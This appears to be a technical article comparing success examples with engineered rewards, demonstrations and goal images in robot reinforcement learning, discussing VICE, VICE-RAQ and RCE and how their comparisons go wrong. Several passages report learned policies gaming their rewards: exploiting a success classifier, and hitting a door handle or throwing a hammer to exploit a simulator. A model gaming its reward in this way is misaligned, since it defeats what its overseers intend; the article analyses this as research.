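# Success examples compared with hand-written rewards, demonstrations and goal images in robot learning

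## Four ways to tell a robot what to do, and how to compare them

A success example is a single observation of the world with a task completed, such as a photograph of a mug on its coaster or the object coordinates that sensors would record at that moment. It does not include the actions that led there. Since 2018, researchers have tried to train robots from collections of success examples instead of using three older ways of specifying a task: a hand-written reward function, a set of full demonstrations, or one image of the desired end state. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses the term example-based control for reinforcement learning in which success examples are the only description of the task.

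Almost anyone can photograph a finished job, but the photograph doesn't show how to do the job, so the robot has to learn that by practice. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how much practice, how many photographs and how much other help the robot needs, and on what the alternatives would require.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. At each step the robot observes a state, such as a camera image or a list of positions, and picks an action, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. After each action the reward function returns a number. One action counts as one environment step, the usual unit of experience, and a run of steps from a starting position to a time limit is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …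 over an episode, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The reward is the only part of this procedure that refers to the task, so any mistake in the reward becomes part of the task the robot is trained to do.

### One book, one shelf, four descriptions

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, gave a real robot arm the task of sliding a book it was holding into an empty slot on a shelf. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the arm started from a different place each time.

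An engineered reward is a reward function that a programmer writes by hand. The shortest version for the book is sparse: it gives 1 when the book stands in a slot and 0 at all other times. A robot that moves at random may never receive the 1, and then it has nothing to learn from. Programmers therefore often write a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress. Adding this kind of guidance is called reward shaping. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) gives a typical example for picking things up, a weighted sum of a term for bringing the hand to the object, a bonus for lifting it a few centimetres, a term for carrying it toward the goal and a final bonus for success. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) describes a similar reward from earlier work on hammering, with terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance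 from hammer to nail, and whether the nail has gone in. For the book, a programmer would have to invent the corresponding terms and tune their weights, then do the same work again for the next task.

Even a one-line reward can depend on a measurement that the real robot doesn't have. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks with sparse rewards. For grasping a bottle, the reward is 10 when the bottle's height z reaches 0.25 m, and the only other terms are small penalties on joint speed and jerky actions that all eight tasks share. A simulator already stores z, because it computes the physics from the position of every object. The real robot has one depth camera, which produces a cloud of points on the surfaces it faces but doesn't label which points belong to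 the bottle. To use the reward on hardware, somebody would have to write a program that finds the bottle and estimates its height, or attach a tracking device to it.

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by doing all the reinforcement learning in simulation and sending only the finished policy to the robot. Average real-world success over the eight tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. The sparse rewards were only partly responsible, because training started from a policy that already imitated between 90 and 170 human demonstrations per task. Researchers who train on the real robot have to measure success there, and Singh and colleagues list what others had installed to do it: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers on doors.

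A demonstration is a recording of the whole task, including the intermediate states and usually the actions. For the book, a person would steer the arm from its starting place to a slot, by remote control or by hand, and repeat this from many starting places. Yu and colleagues used an Apple Vision Pro headset to track an operator's hand and map its motion onto the robot, and collected 890 recordings. The robot can copy the actions directly, or an algorithm can infer a reward from the recordings (inverse reinforcement learning). Of the four descriptions, only demonstrations show a route to the goal. But they require a person who can do the task with the robot's body, which takes skill when the robot has a many-jointed hand.

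A goal image takes far less work to provide. The person puts the book in a slot and takes one photograph, and the robot learns to reach the exact state in the picture. But Singh and colleagues point out that a policy trained on this image would carry the book to that particular slot from every starting position, even if another empty slot were closer. If the reward compares images pixel by pixel, a change in lighting or a shifted neighbouring book also counts as distance from the goal.

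With success examples, the person places the book by hand, photographs it, moves it to another slot and photographs it again. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 such images. Because the images cover the different slots, they show that any slot is acceptable. The person doesn't need to be able to operate the robot, and Eysenbach adds that they can even be bad at the task, as long as they can identify the few moments when they happened to solve it. Eysenbach and colleagues note that with only one success example the problem becomes ordinary goal-reaching, so a goal image is the special case of a single example. They also show that examples alone do not determine the reward, since a state may be common in the set only because of the collector's habits.

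### Turning examples into a reward

The usual bridge from photographs to reinforcement learning is a success classifier, a model that takes an observation s and outputs the probability p(success | s) that it shows the completed task. The success examples serve as its positive training data and other observations as its negatives. Singh and colleagues then use the logarithm of that probability as the reward:

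r(s) = log p(success | s)

If the reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's probability p, an image with p = 0.9 gets about −0.1 and an image with p = 0.01 gets about −4.6. The maximum reward is 0, at p = 1. If the arm carries the book from the far side of the table to the edge of the shelf and p rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward rises from −4.6 to −2.3. A sparse reward would be 0 at both places, because the book isn't in a slot at either. The logarithm helps most early in training, when p is low, because doubling p always adds about 0.7 to the reward, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much as going from 0.5 to 1.

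This grading is not guaranteed. A neural network may output almost exactly 0 for everything except a finished task, which leaves the reward flat until success, like a sparse reward. To smooth it, Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on blended images, a technique called mixup. For example, a blend of 70% success photograph and 30% ordinary photograph gets the label 0.7. In their simulated tests, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance on pushing a mug. Even a smooth classifier grades images by their resemblance to the success examples, and resemblance may not match progress. A book pressed against the front of the shelf may look nearly shelved even though the robot still has to pull it back before it can go in.

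There is good evidence that a graded signal is useful. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reports much faster learning when a sparse reward is supplemented with a term that favours staying close to earlier successful attempts and away from failed ones.

A learned reward also has a weakness that a correct hand-written rule lacks, called classifier exploitation. The policy drifts toward any state with a high score, including states unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where the score may be wrong. One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier with the robot's own recent states as negatives. Another is to have a person label a few of the states that the classifier scores highest, which adds human work.

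### What to count

A fair account of any method lists five things it needs: success examples, labels that a person gives during training, demonstrations or corrections (when a person takes over the controls mid-attempt), environment steps or robot hours, and instrumentation. The two real-robot experiments in the table below used success examples. One is by Singh and colleagues. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the other, in which an arm learned to open a drawer and a door. The robot also practised auxiliary tasks, simple reusable skills that help it explore. For contrast, the table includes what Yu and colleagues used.

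| | Success examples | Labels during training | Demonstrations | Robot experience in training | Instrumentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 per task | 25 to 75 | none | 6,200 to 25,000 steps, 1.5 to 4 hours | camera only |
| Ablett and colleagues | 50 per task, plus sets for reaching and grasping | none | none | about 100 to 200 minutes | printed position tag on the drawer or door |
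| Yu and colleagues | none | none | 90 to 170 per task | simulation only | scanned copy of the scene, with object positions |

Comparing the methods on any single column would be misleading. Ablett and colleagues collected all their real-world examples in under a minute by moving the arm to finished positions by hand, so the examples were a negligible part of the total effort. The hours of robot time and the tag that gave the policy the drawer's position as a number were larger parts. Singh and colleagues' robot worked from raw images and needed no tag, but a person had to answer questions while it trained.

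The number of steps a robot takes per hour also varies between experiments. Singh and colleagues' mug-pushing run took about 90 minutes for 6,200 steps, or roughly 70 steps a minute, while Ablett and colleagues' robot ran at about 250 a minute. One method can therefore need fewer steps than another but more hours. Simulated steps are also far easier to collect than real ones.

### How comparisons go wrong

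The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the field "unusually easy to mis-evaluate". Comparisons between kinds of task description are easier to get wrong than most, because the description, the algorithm and the amount of information tend to change together.

Some comparisons give one side less information than it was designed to use. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their algorithm, recursive classification of examples (RCE), with several methods built for full demonstrations, and gave all of them only success examples. This is a fair test of which algorithm makes the best use of success examples, but it can't show that success examples are as good as demonstrations, because no method received any demonstrations. A reader who sees the imitation methods lose by a wide margin could easily conclude that success examples are just as good.

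Researchers may create success examples by editing a simulation, which a user with a real robot cannot do. For the drawer task, Eysenbach and colleagues drew a random coordinate for the open drawer and placed the simulated gripper on its handle. For a table-clearing task, they deleted the object from the scene. These examples take no work to collect, are perfectly labelled and are evenly spread, unlike photographs taken in a kitchen. For their door and hammer tasks, they took the examples from the last 50 observations of recorded human demonstrations, so the examples, which are supposed to take less work than demonstrations, depended on them. Experiments like these test whether an algorithm can learn from examples, but not how much human work the examples save.

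The comparison also depends on how policies are scored. The success rate is the share of test trials in which the robot completes the task. Return is summed reward, and a high return does not always mean a high success rate. Eysenbach and colleagues scored the drawer task by how far the drawer moved and the pushing task by how far the puck travelled toward its goal, which gives credit for partial progress. Ablett and colleagues found policies that earned high return on the door and hammer tasks by exploiting the simulator. One hit the door handle without grasping it, and another threw the hammer. They modified the tasks to prevent this, but still report return on tasks that have no success measure.

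Reward functions also change between versions of a benchmark. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) showed this for Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated arm tasks. Its original reward for picking up and placing an object peaked at about 1,200, and an undocumented later version peaked at 10, but researchers kept comparing results across the two. In one published comparison on ten tasks, the algorithm MOORE had a success rate of 88.7% and another, Soft Modularization, had 71.8%. When McLean and colleagues ran both on the newer reward, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%. A comparison with a hand-written reward is therefore incomplete unless it states the reward's version.

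Chance affects results more than most learning curves suggest. Results differ between independent training runs, called seeds, even with identical settings. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 seeds as standard practice. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval averaged over tasks narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. On two tasks the interval was wider at 20 seeds than at three, because the first three runs had happened to agree. The simulated experiments of Singh, Eysenbach and Ablett and their colleagues all use five seeds, which is enough to establish a large gap between methods but not a small one. Real-robot tests provide even less evidence. Singh and colleagues tested each trained policy ten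 times, and ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

The hardest fault to spot in a comparison is a difference between the learning algorithms used with each kind of feedback. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that RCE clearly beat SQIL, a method that assigns reward 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else. Their RCE computed its learning targets over ten steps at a time, which they found important, but their SQIL did not. Ablett and colleagues reran the comparison in the original code with that change added to SQIL, and the two methods performed almost identically. SQIL with its original loss function did better than both on average. Since implementation details can reverse the order of two methods that use the same examples, a comparison between examples and demonstrations also needs to keep the algorithm fixed and change only the feedback.

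## Mazes, a walking robot and a pushing arm: the 2018 VICE experiments

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), Fu, Singh and colleagues compared several rewards on the same simulated tasks. One came from a success classifier that they trained once and then froze. Another came from their VICE method, which kept retraining the classifier while the robot learned. The third was the true sparse reward, and on one task they also tested a dense engineered reward.

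### Why a frozen classifier fails

A classifier needs negative examples, and the easiest way to get them is to have the robot move at random for a while. Every state it passes through becomes a negative, and the classifier learns to separate those states from the success examples. Its output then serves as the reward for the rest of training.

An improving policy soon reaches states that random movement didn't cover, and there it begins to exploit the classifier. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives an example in which an arm should push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier outputs a success probability of 1.0 while the object is still off the marker, because the arm has moved in an unusual way that was absent from the negative examples.

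To prevent this, a user would have to supply negative examples from every part of the space the robot might visit. Nobody can list in advance all the odd positions a seven-jointed arm can get into, and collecting the examples would take far more work than photographing a few finished tasks.

### The loop

VICE takes its negatives from the policy itself. Training starts with a set of success examples, an untrained policy and an untrained classifier, and then repeats four steps:

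1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Label everything recorded as negative, whatever happened in it.
3. Retrain the classifier to separate these negatives from the success examples.
4. Improve the policy on the reward that the new classifier gives, and return to step 1.

If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as success, it goes there often, so that state soon becomes common among the negative examples and its score falls. The user supplies no negatives. Researchers call these adversarial negatives because the classifier and the policy work against each other. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

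Once the policy begins to succeed, Step 2 labels its successes as failures, but the method still works because the same kind of state also appears among the positives. Suppose that states with the object on the marker make up 30% of the success examples and 10% of the states the policy currently visits. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier's best output for such a state is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A false success never appears in the examples, so its best output is 0 however often the policy visits it. Once the policy visits the same states as the examples, in the same proportions, the best output is 0.5 everywhere and the classifier can no longer separate the two sets.

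There is also a statistical argument for using the policy's states. Fu and colleagues fit a model to make the success examples as probable as possible. Because probabilities must add up to one, raising the model's score on the examples means lowering it elsewhere, especially where it is currently high. Searching all possible images for those high-scoring states is infeasible, but the policy is already training to reach them, so its recent experience is a usable sample of them.

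The classifier has a fixed form, which Fu and colleagues took from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

D is the classifier's output, the estimated probability that state s and action a came from the success examples. The term π(a|s) is how likely the current policy is to pick action a in state s. The computer can calculate it exactly, because the policy is its own network. Only p is left to learn, and p is the part that carries information about the task. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D / (1 − D) equals p / π, this simplifies to

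log p(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The first term rewards states and actions that look like success, and the second rewards actions the policy rarely chooses, which keeps its behaviour varied. With p = 0.8 and π = 0.2, D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. With p = 0.05 and the same π, D is 0.2 and the reward is about −1.39.

This algebra is relevant to an objection in the conference reviews of *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. One reviewer saw a big gap between theory and practice, because the theorems use the log-probability of success as the reward while the algorithm used the difference of two logarithms. The same reviewer couldn't tell whether the classifier contained π. If it does, the gap mostly disappears, because the difference of logarithms equals the log-probability of success plus the variety bonus already in the theory. The published version includes π in the classifier,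 and the reviewer raised the score after reading the reply.

In practice, though, this form requires slightly more than success examples, because evaluating π(a|s) on an example requires the action that went with it, and a photograph of a finished task doesn't record one. The published algorithm starts from states and actions, even though the description of the experiments mentions only states. In a 2019 follow-up by several of the same researchers, Singh and colleagues call the need for actions unnatural for a user and remove it.

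### Succeeding once or succeeding throughout

The "events" in the name are successes. Fu and colleagues treat success as an event that may or may not happen at each step, and redefine the reward as the logarithm of its probability. The user can then choose how often the event should happen. Under the ANY query, the policy should succeed at least once before the episode ends, and under the ALL query, at every step.

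The difference shows up in a three-step episode. Suppose one policy has a success probability of 0.5 at each step, and another has 0.1, then 0.9, then 0.1. The probability of succeeding at all three steps is 0.125 for the steady policy and 0.009 for the other, so ALL favours the steady one. The probability of succeeding at least once is 0.875 for the steady policy and 0.919 for the other, so ANY favours the brief burst. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a variety bonus corresponds to ALL. ANY needs a new rule for computing the value of a step, which Fu and colleagues derive:

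Q = log(p + (1 − p) · e^Q′)

Here p is the chance of success now and Q′ is the value of the next step. In words, the policy either succeeds now, or fails now and succeeds later.

Fu and colleagues first tested the two queries without a learned classifier, using hand-written success probabilities based on distance to a target. In one task, a simulated arm threw a block at a target. The average distance from the target was about the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but the closest approach was better under ANY, at 0.25 against 0.36. In the other task, which used a simulated runner with six joints, the reported closest approach was also better under ANY, at 0.97 against 2.01. The 2.01 is hard to accept, because the average distance for the same entry is 1.33, and the closest approach can't be farther away than the average. Either the two columns use different measures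 or one number is wrong.

With learned classifiers, the choice between the ALL and ANY queries made little difference to VICE. Its final distances were 0.20 (ALL) and 0.23 (ANY) on the maze, 0.64 and 0.62 on the walking robot, and 0.09 and 0.11 on the pushing arm.

### Three simulated tasks

In the maze task, a point slides through a small maze to a goal. The policy receives a 64 × 64 pixel overhead image and sets the forces on the point. Fu and colleagues supplied 1,000 success examples.

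The walking robot is the "ant", a standard simulated robot with four legs that has to crawl to a spot 3 m from where it starts. The policy receives the joint angles and the body's position, not images, and controls the torque at each joint. There were 500 success examples for this task.

The pusher is a seven-jointed arm that must push a cylinder to a goal position. Its policy receives a 64 × 64 image plus the joint angles and velocities, and training used 10,000 success examples.

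The frozen classifier used the same success examples, with an equal number of negative examples from a random policy. The true sparse reward was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 outside it. Each method ran five times per task and was scored by its final distance to the goal, so lower is better. The table gives the results under the ANY query, with the spread over the five runs in brackets. The sparse reward has a single result per task, used for both queries.

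| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 3.93 (1.56) | 0.62 (0.55) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE's gain over the frozen classifier is convincing for the ant and the pusher but not for the maze. With the frozen classifier, the ant finished farther from the goal on average than the 3 m at which it started, so it would have done better by staying still. Under the ALL query it finished 2.71 m away, which is hardly any progress. On the pusher, the frozen classifier finished more than twice as far from the goal as VICE, and results barely varied between runs. On the maze, VICE is ahead by 0.14, but with spreads of 0.21 and 0.15 over five runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

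The frozen classifier is also a weak baseline. Its negatives come only from random movement, and anyone serious about using one would add some obvious near misses, such as the cylinder lying just short of the goal. The experiments show that retraining on the policy's states works better than doing nothing about exploitation, but not how it compares with a modest effort to collect better negatives by hand.

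### Beating the true reward, and losing to it

More surprisingly, on the ant and pusher tasks, training with VICE's learned reward led to final positions closer to the goal than training with the true sparse reward it imitates.

Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to reward shaping. The learned probability can rise before the cylinder has ever entered the goal region, while the sparse reward stays at 0. The results fit this explanation, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it separately, for example by rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1 and checking whether the advantage disappears.

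The evidence is also stronger for the pusher than for the ant. If the bracketed figures are standard deviations, as is usual, the pusher gap of 0.06 is about four times its standard error. Chance alone seldom produces a gap that large, so the result is solid for a comparison of five runs. The ant gap of 0.99 is only about one and a half times its standard error of about 0.65, which makes it only weak evidence. The spread of 1.35 around an average of 1.61 suggests that some of the sparse-reward ants reached the goal while others stayed near the start, and two or three luckier runs could have changed the ranking.

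VICE and the sparse-reward baseline each had useful information that the other lacked. The baseline received the true reward at every step and VICE never did, which is why Fu and colleagues describe VICE as learning from much weaker supervision. But VICE had 10,000 pictures of the finished task from the beginning, while the baseline had no information about the goal until it reached it by chance.

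On the maze the order reversed, and the sparse reward did better than VICE. It finished at 0.11 with almost no variation between runs, while VICE finished at 0.23 with a lot of variation. This is probably because the maze is small enough for a randomly moving point to reach the goal region by chance. After that, exploration is no longer a problem, and the sparse reward, unlike the classifier, is never wrong.

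Walls may have made the 2018 maze harder for VICE. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) later studied why classifier rewards do badly in mazes. A classifier trained until it fits its data perfectly can separate the success examples from everything else so sharply that the reward is almost flat wherever the policy actually is. Standard methods of smoothing the classifier can produce a reward that slopes the wrong way. In their mazes, VICE rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, so the policy pressed toward the goal and got stuck. This is only a plausible explanation of the 2018 result, because the earlier maze was different and its classifier worked from images. Still, it shows that the pusher's advantage and the maze's problem can have the same source, since scoring a state by its resemblance to success helps when the direct way to the goal is open but misleads when a wall is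 in between.

### One engineered reward, on one task

Only the pusher had a comparison with a dense engineered reward. The formula was

r = −0.2 · ‖x_block − x_arm‖ − ‖x_block − x_goal‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two positions. The reward is always negative and rises toward 0 as the arm nears the cylinder and the cylinder nears the goal. With the arm 0.5 from the cylinder and the cylinder 0.2 from the goal, the reward is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. Moving the cylinder closer to the goal earns five times as much as moving the arm the same distance closer to the cylinder, so the first term mainly gets the arm started.

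Averaged over five seeds, VICE reached performance that Fu and colleagues call comparable to that of this engineered reward. This is a good result because VICE learned from images and success examples, while the engineered reward used the cylinder's exact position, which a robot working from a camera usually doesn't have. The engineered reward's second term is also the quantity that the final score measures.

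The comparison with a hand-written reward covers only one formula, with one choice of weights, on one task. Pushing a cylinder across a table is an easy task to write a shaped reward for, since distance to the goal is a fair measure of progress. The maze would have been a more informative second case, because straight-line distance is misleading there and a programmer would have to measure distance along the corridors instead. The ant experiment, which tested the classifier on a many-jointed body, also had no comparison with a hand-written reward.

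The 2018 experiments don't compare VICE with learning from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues present VICE as a generalisation of inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't need full demonstrations, and they took the classifier's form from a 2017 inverse reinforcement learning method. Running that method on recorded pushes would have shown what the robot loses when it sees only successful end states. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether 10,000 success examples work better or worse than, say, 20 demonstrations. They also can't show an advantage over describing a single end state, because every task had one goal position.

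### Steps and photographs

VICE improved its policy with a variant of TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, so each update used only experience from the current policy and then discarded it. Singh and colleagues estimate that this takes millions of samples. That is practical in simulation, but a real robot working at about 70 steps a minute, the pace of their mug-pushing run, would need roughly ten days without a break to collect one million. Their 2019 version reuses old experience so that it needs fewer samples.

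Published figures for the number of success examples VICE needs vary widely. The 2018 paper used 500 to 10,000, depending on the task. Singh and colleagues write that VICE usually needs "on the order of 50K" when it works from images, but elsewhere in the same paper they cite the 2018 work and say it sometimes needs as many as several thousand. Singh's article also says thousands. The published results support the lower figures. The 50,000 may come from experience with harder image tasks, but no experiment in either paper measures it.

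Fu and colleagues also did not vary the number of examples on any task. Ten thousand were enough for the pusher, but it is unknown whether 1,000 would have worked as well. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where a program can repeatedly place the cylinder at the goal and save an image. A person who arranged a real scene and photographed it every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to collect 10,000 examples and almost 140 hours for 50,000.

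## Eighty photographs and a few dozen questions: the 2019 real-robot experiments

In 2019 Singh and colleagues reduced the robot experience and the number of photographs that VICE needs, which made it possible to train a real arm. They switched to a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience and had a person answer a few dozen yes-or-no questions during training. They call the questioning part RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries, and the combined method VICE-RAQ.

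### Learning from stored experience

VICE-RAQ trains its policy with soft actor-critic. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state, and the policy shifts toward actions with high estimates. The algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that much earlier versions of the policy took. It stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This reuse is probably much of the reason VICE-RAQ needs less robot time than the 2018 version.

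The buffer holds states and actions but no rewards. Each time the algorithm draws a stored step, it computes the reward with the newest classifier. If it reused the original rewards, the critic would keep learning from classifier mistakes that later training had corrected.

The classifier's negative examples also come from the buffer. Strictly, the algorithm should weight each old state by how likely the current policy is to reach it now. Singh and colleagues left the weights out because earlier work had found that they could be dropped in theory and in practice. Leaving them out changes the scores a little. In the earlier example, a real success makes up 30% of the success examples and the best classifier output for it is 0.75. If older failures fill most of the buffer and the real success makes up only 2% of it, the best output rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or about 0.94. Real successes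 therefore keep a higher reward. However, a newly discovered false success is also rare in the buffer, so the classifier may take longer to learn that it is false.

The 2018 classifier needed an action with every success example. VICE-RAQ samples that action from the current policy, so a user can supply plain photographs. Singh and colleagues argue that training still ends with the same result, because by then the policy chooses the actions an expert would choose. This argument applies only to the end of training.

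### Which image to ask about

At fixed intervals, the system picks one image from those recorded since the last question and shows it to a person, who answers whether it shows the completed task. It picks the image with the highest success score:

k = argmax log p(success | sₜ), over all steps t since the last question

A more common choice in active learning, the study of which data are most worth labelling, is the image the classifier is least certain about, with p closest to 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this rule didn't work very well. Suppose the robot has recorded one image with p = 0.97, in which the arm is in an odd position and the mug is nowhere near the coaster, and another with p = 0.5, in which the mug is halfway there. The uncertainty rule would select the second for labelling. But the first earns a reward of about −0.03 and the second only −0.69, so the policy is already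 moving toward the odd arm position. A label on the first image matters more because the classifier most needs to be accurate where the policy is going.

The highest-score rule also makes better use of a small number of questions. Failures are easy to collect and successes are rare, so most images with middling scores would get the answer "no". Choosing questions by uncertainty also made the results worse in some tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people about the cases on which several reward models disagreed most.

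RAQ can also run without VICE. It then starts with a set of labelled successes and failures, adds each image a person labels in answer to a query, and retrains the classifier on these images alone. A "no" is valuable here because it directly corrects an image the classifier wrongly judged a success.

In VICE-RAQ, a "yes" adds the image to the success examples, but a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already counts every state the robot visits as a negative. Regular retraining therefore catches false successes without help from the questions, which undercuts the main reason Singh and colleagues give for asking about the highest-scoring image. That image is still a sensible choice, since it is the most likely to get a "yes". But questions asked before the robot's first success have no effect, and until then the robot depends on the original photographs and on a classifier that gives partial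 credit.

The extra positives matter because a neural network can memorise 80 photographs. Once the robot starts succeeding, its successes enter the negatives, and the classifier could learn to separate them from the photographs by an irrelevant detail, such as the arm's position. Adding confirmed successes from the robot's camera to the positives makes that harder.

Partial credit comes largely from mixup, which trains the classifier on blended images. Each image's share of a blend is random, and a setting called α controls how often the shares are nearly equal. Singh and colleagues believe the smoother reward explains why their robot learned so quickly. They tested mixup's effect only in simulation, so it isn't clear how much it contributed on the real arm. Researchers kept using mixup. For example, *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) combines it with randomly cropped images and another smoothing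 method in a VICE classifier.

### Three simulated tasks with ten examples each

The simulated tests used a seven-jointed arm whose only input was a 48 × 48 pixel image. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table. Each task started with 10 success examples, and each method ran with five random seeds.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | VICE alone | RAQ alone | Frozen classifier | True sparse reward |
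|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug pushing | solved in every run | solved in every run | solved in some runs | solved in some runs | solved in some runs |
| Door opening | nearly 100% success in every run | mixed | mixed | failed in almost every run | failed in almost every run |
| Ball lifting | best by a wide margin | slightly better than RAQ | slightly worse than VICE | failed in most runs | failed in most runs |

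VICE-RAQ was the most dependable method. VICE and RAQ often worked on their own, but their results varied a lot between seeds. The paper is inconsistent about mug pushing. Its text lists RAQ among the methods that succeeded only in some runs, while the caption of the results chart describes RAQ as comparable to VICE-RAQ. The advantage of combining the two methods is therefore clear only on the door and ball tasks.

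The true sparse reward lost, as it had on the 2018 pushing arm, probably because an arm that moves at random rarely opens a door by 45 degrees. Singh and colleagues didn't include a dense engineered reward, though they could have written one in a few lines because the simulator provides the door's angle and the ball's position. The simulated results therefore show that a classifier can beat a sparse reward, but not how it compares with a dense one.

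The number of questions also differed between tasks. The system asked one every 25,000 steps on the mug-pushing task, every 10,000 on the door and every 1,000 on the ball. Over the 500,000, 300,000 and 800,000 steps shown in the learning curves, that works out to 20, 30 and about 800 questions. Singh and colleagues' published code also gives 30 for the door, with one question every ten rounds over 300 training rounds. "A few dozen questions" is therefore accurate for the door and the mug, but the ball task received far more, and no experiment tested whether 50 would have been enough.

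### Three tasks on a real arm

The real robot was a Sawyer, also a seven-jointed arm. Its policy received an 84 × 84 colour image and chose where to move the gripper. It didn't receive the joint angles or the gripper's position as numbers.

In the pushing task, the arm had to push a mug completely onto a coaster from varying starting positions. In the draping task, it started with a cloth in its gripper and had to lay it over a box like a tablecloth, without wrinkling it. In the bookshelf task, it had to slide a book into any of several open slots. The person supplied 80 success examples for each task.

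| Task | Steps | Robot time | Questions | Total images labelled | Questions as a share of steps | Average time between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 6,200 | 90 minutes | 25 | 105 | 0.4% | 3.6 minutes |
| Draping | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 130 | 0.2% | 4.8 minutes |
| Bookshelf | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 155 | 0.4% | 2.4 minutes |

The questions covered fewer than one image in 200. Labelling every image would have required 6,200 to 25,000 answers per task, and Singh points out that the person would then in effect be supplying the reward by hand. The results below are success rates over ten test trials.

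| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ alone | VICE alone | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The frozen classifier failed all 30 trials, 10 on each of three tasks. This agrees with the 2018 results, and the evidence here comes from real camera images. Ten failures on a single task are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%, but 30 failures across all three tasks rule out a useful method.

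The questions made a clear difference on the pushing task. VICE alone never succeeded with the 80 photographs, while VICE-RAQ succeeded every time with the same photographs and 25 answers. On the bookshelf task, VICE-RAQ succeeded in all ten trials and VICE alone in six. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the questions helped is weaker there. On draping, the questions made no measurable difference because VICE alone already had a perfect score. The draping run was also the longest, which may have given VICE enough time to learn the task without them.

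The ten trials measure how reliably a trained policy works, not how reliably training produces a good one. Singh and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the real arm. In simulation, VICE and RAQ succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, so a 0% in the table could reflect one unlucky run. VICE alone solved the simulated pushing task in all five runs with only ten examples, yet failed completely on the real one with 80. A plausible explanation is that the simulated runs lasted up to 500,000 steps, while the real one ended after 6,200. The real results therefore show that the questions helped within a few hours of robot time, but not that VICE would fail with more.

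### The person's time

If each photograph takes ten seconds to arrange and take, 80 of them take about 13 minutes, though cloth probably takes longer to arrange than a mug. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short video clips. Judging a single image should be no slower, so 75 answers should take about six minutes at most. The bigger burden is that the person has to be available every few minutes for up to four hours.

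The label counts also leave out resets. After each trial, the mug has to be returned to a starting position before the next trial can begin. In a follow-up paper, *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), who include several of the same researchers, write that a person did this by hand in the 2019 robot tests. The questions therefore interrupted someone who already had to stay by the robot.

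Zhu and colleagues then trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve and slide beads along a rod, using camera images and a VICE reward, without a person to reset the scene or answer questions. The existing method, off-policy VICE, failed from most starting positions. They attribute such failures to the robot staying close to the goal once it gets there, so that it never practises reaching the goal from elsewhere. They therefore alternated the task policy with a second policy rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, which scatters the objects again. The hand then learned to move the beads in about 5 hours and turn the valve in about 17. The Sawyer had taken 1.5 to 4 hours. The comparison is rough because the robot and tasks were different, but it suggests that manual resets had saved a good deal of robot time.

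### The engineered reward that couldn't see the cloth

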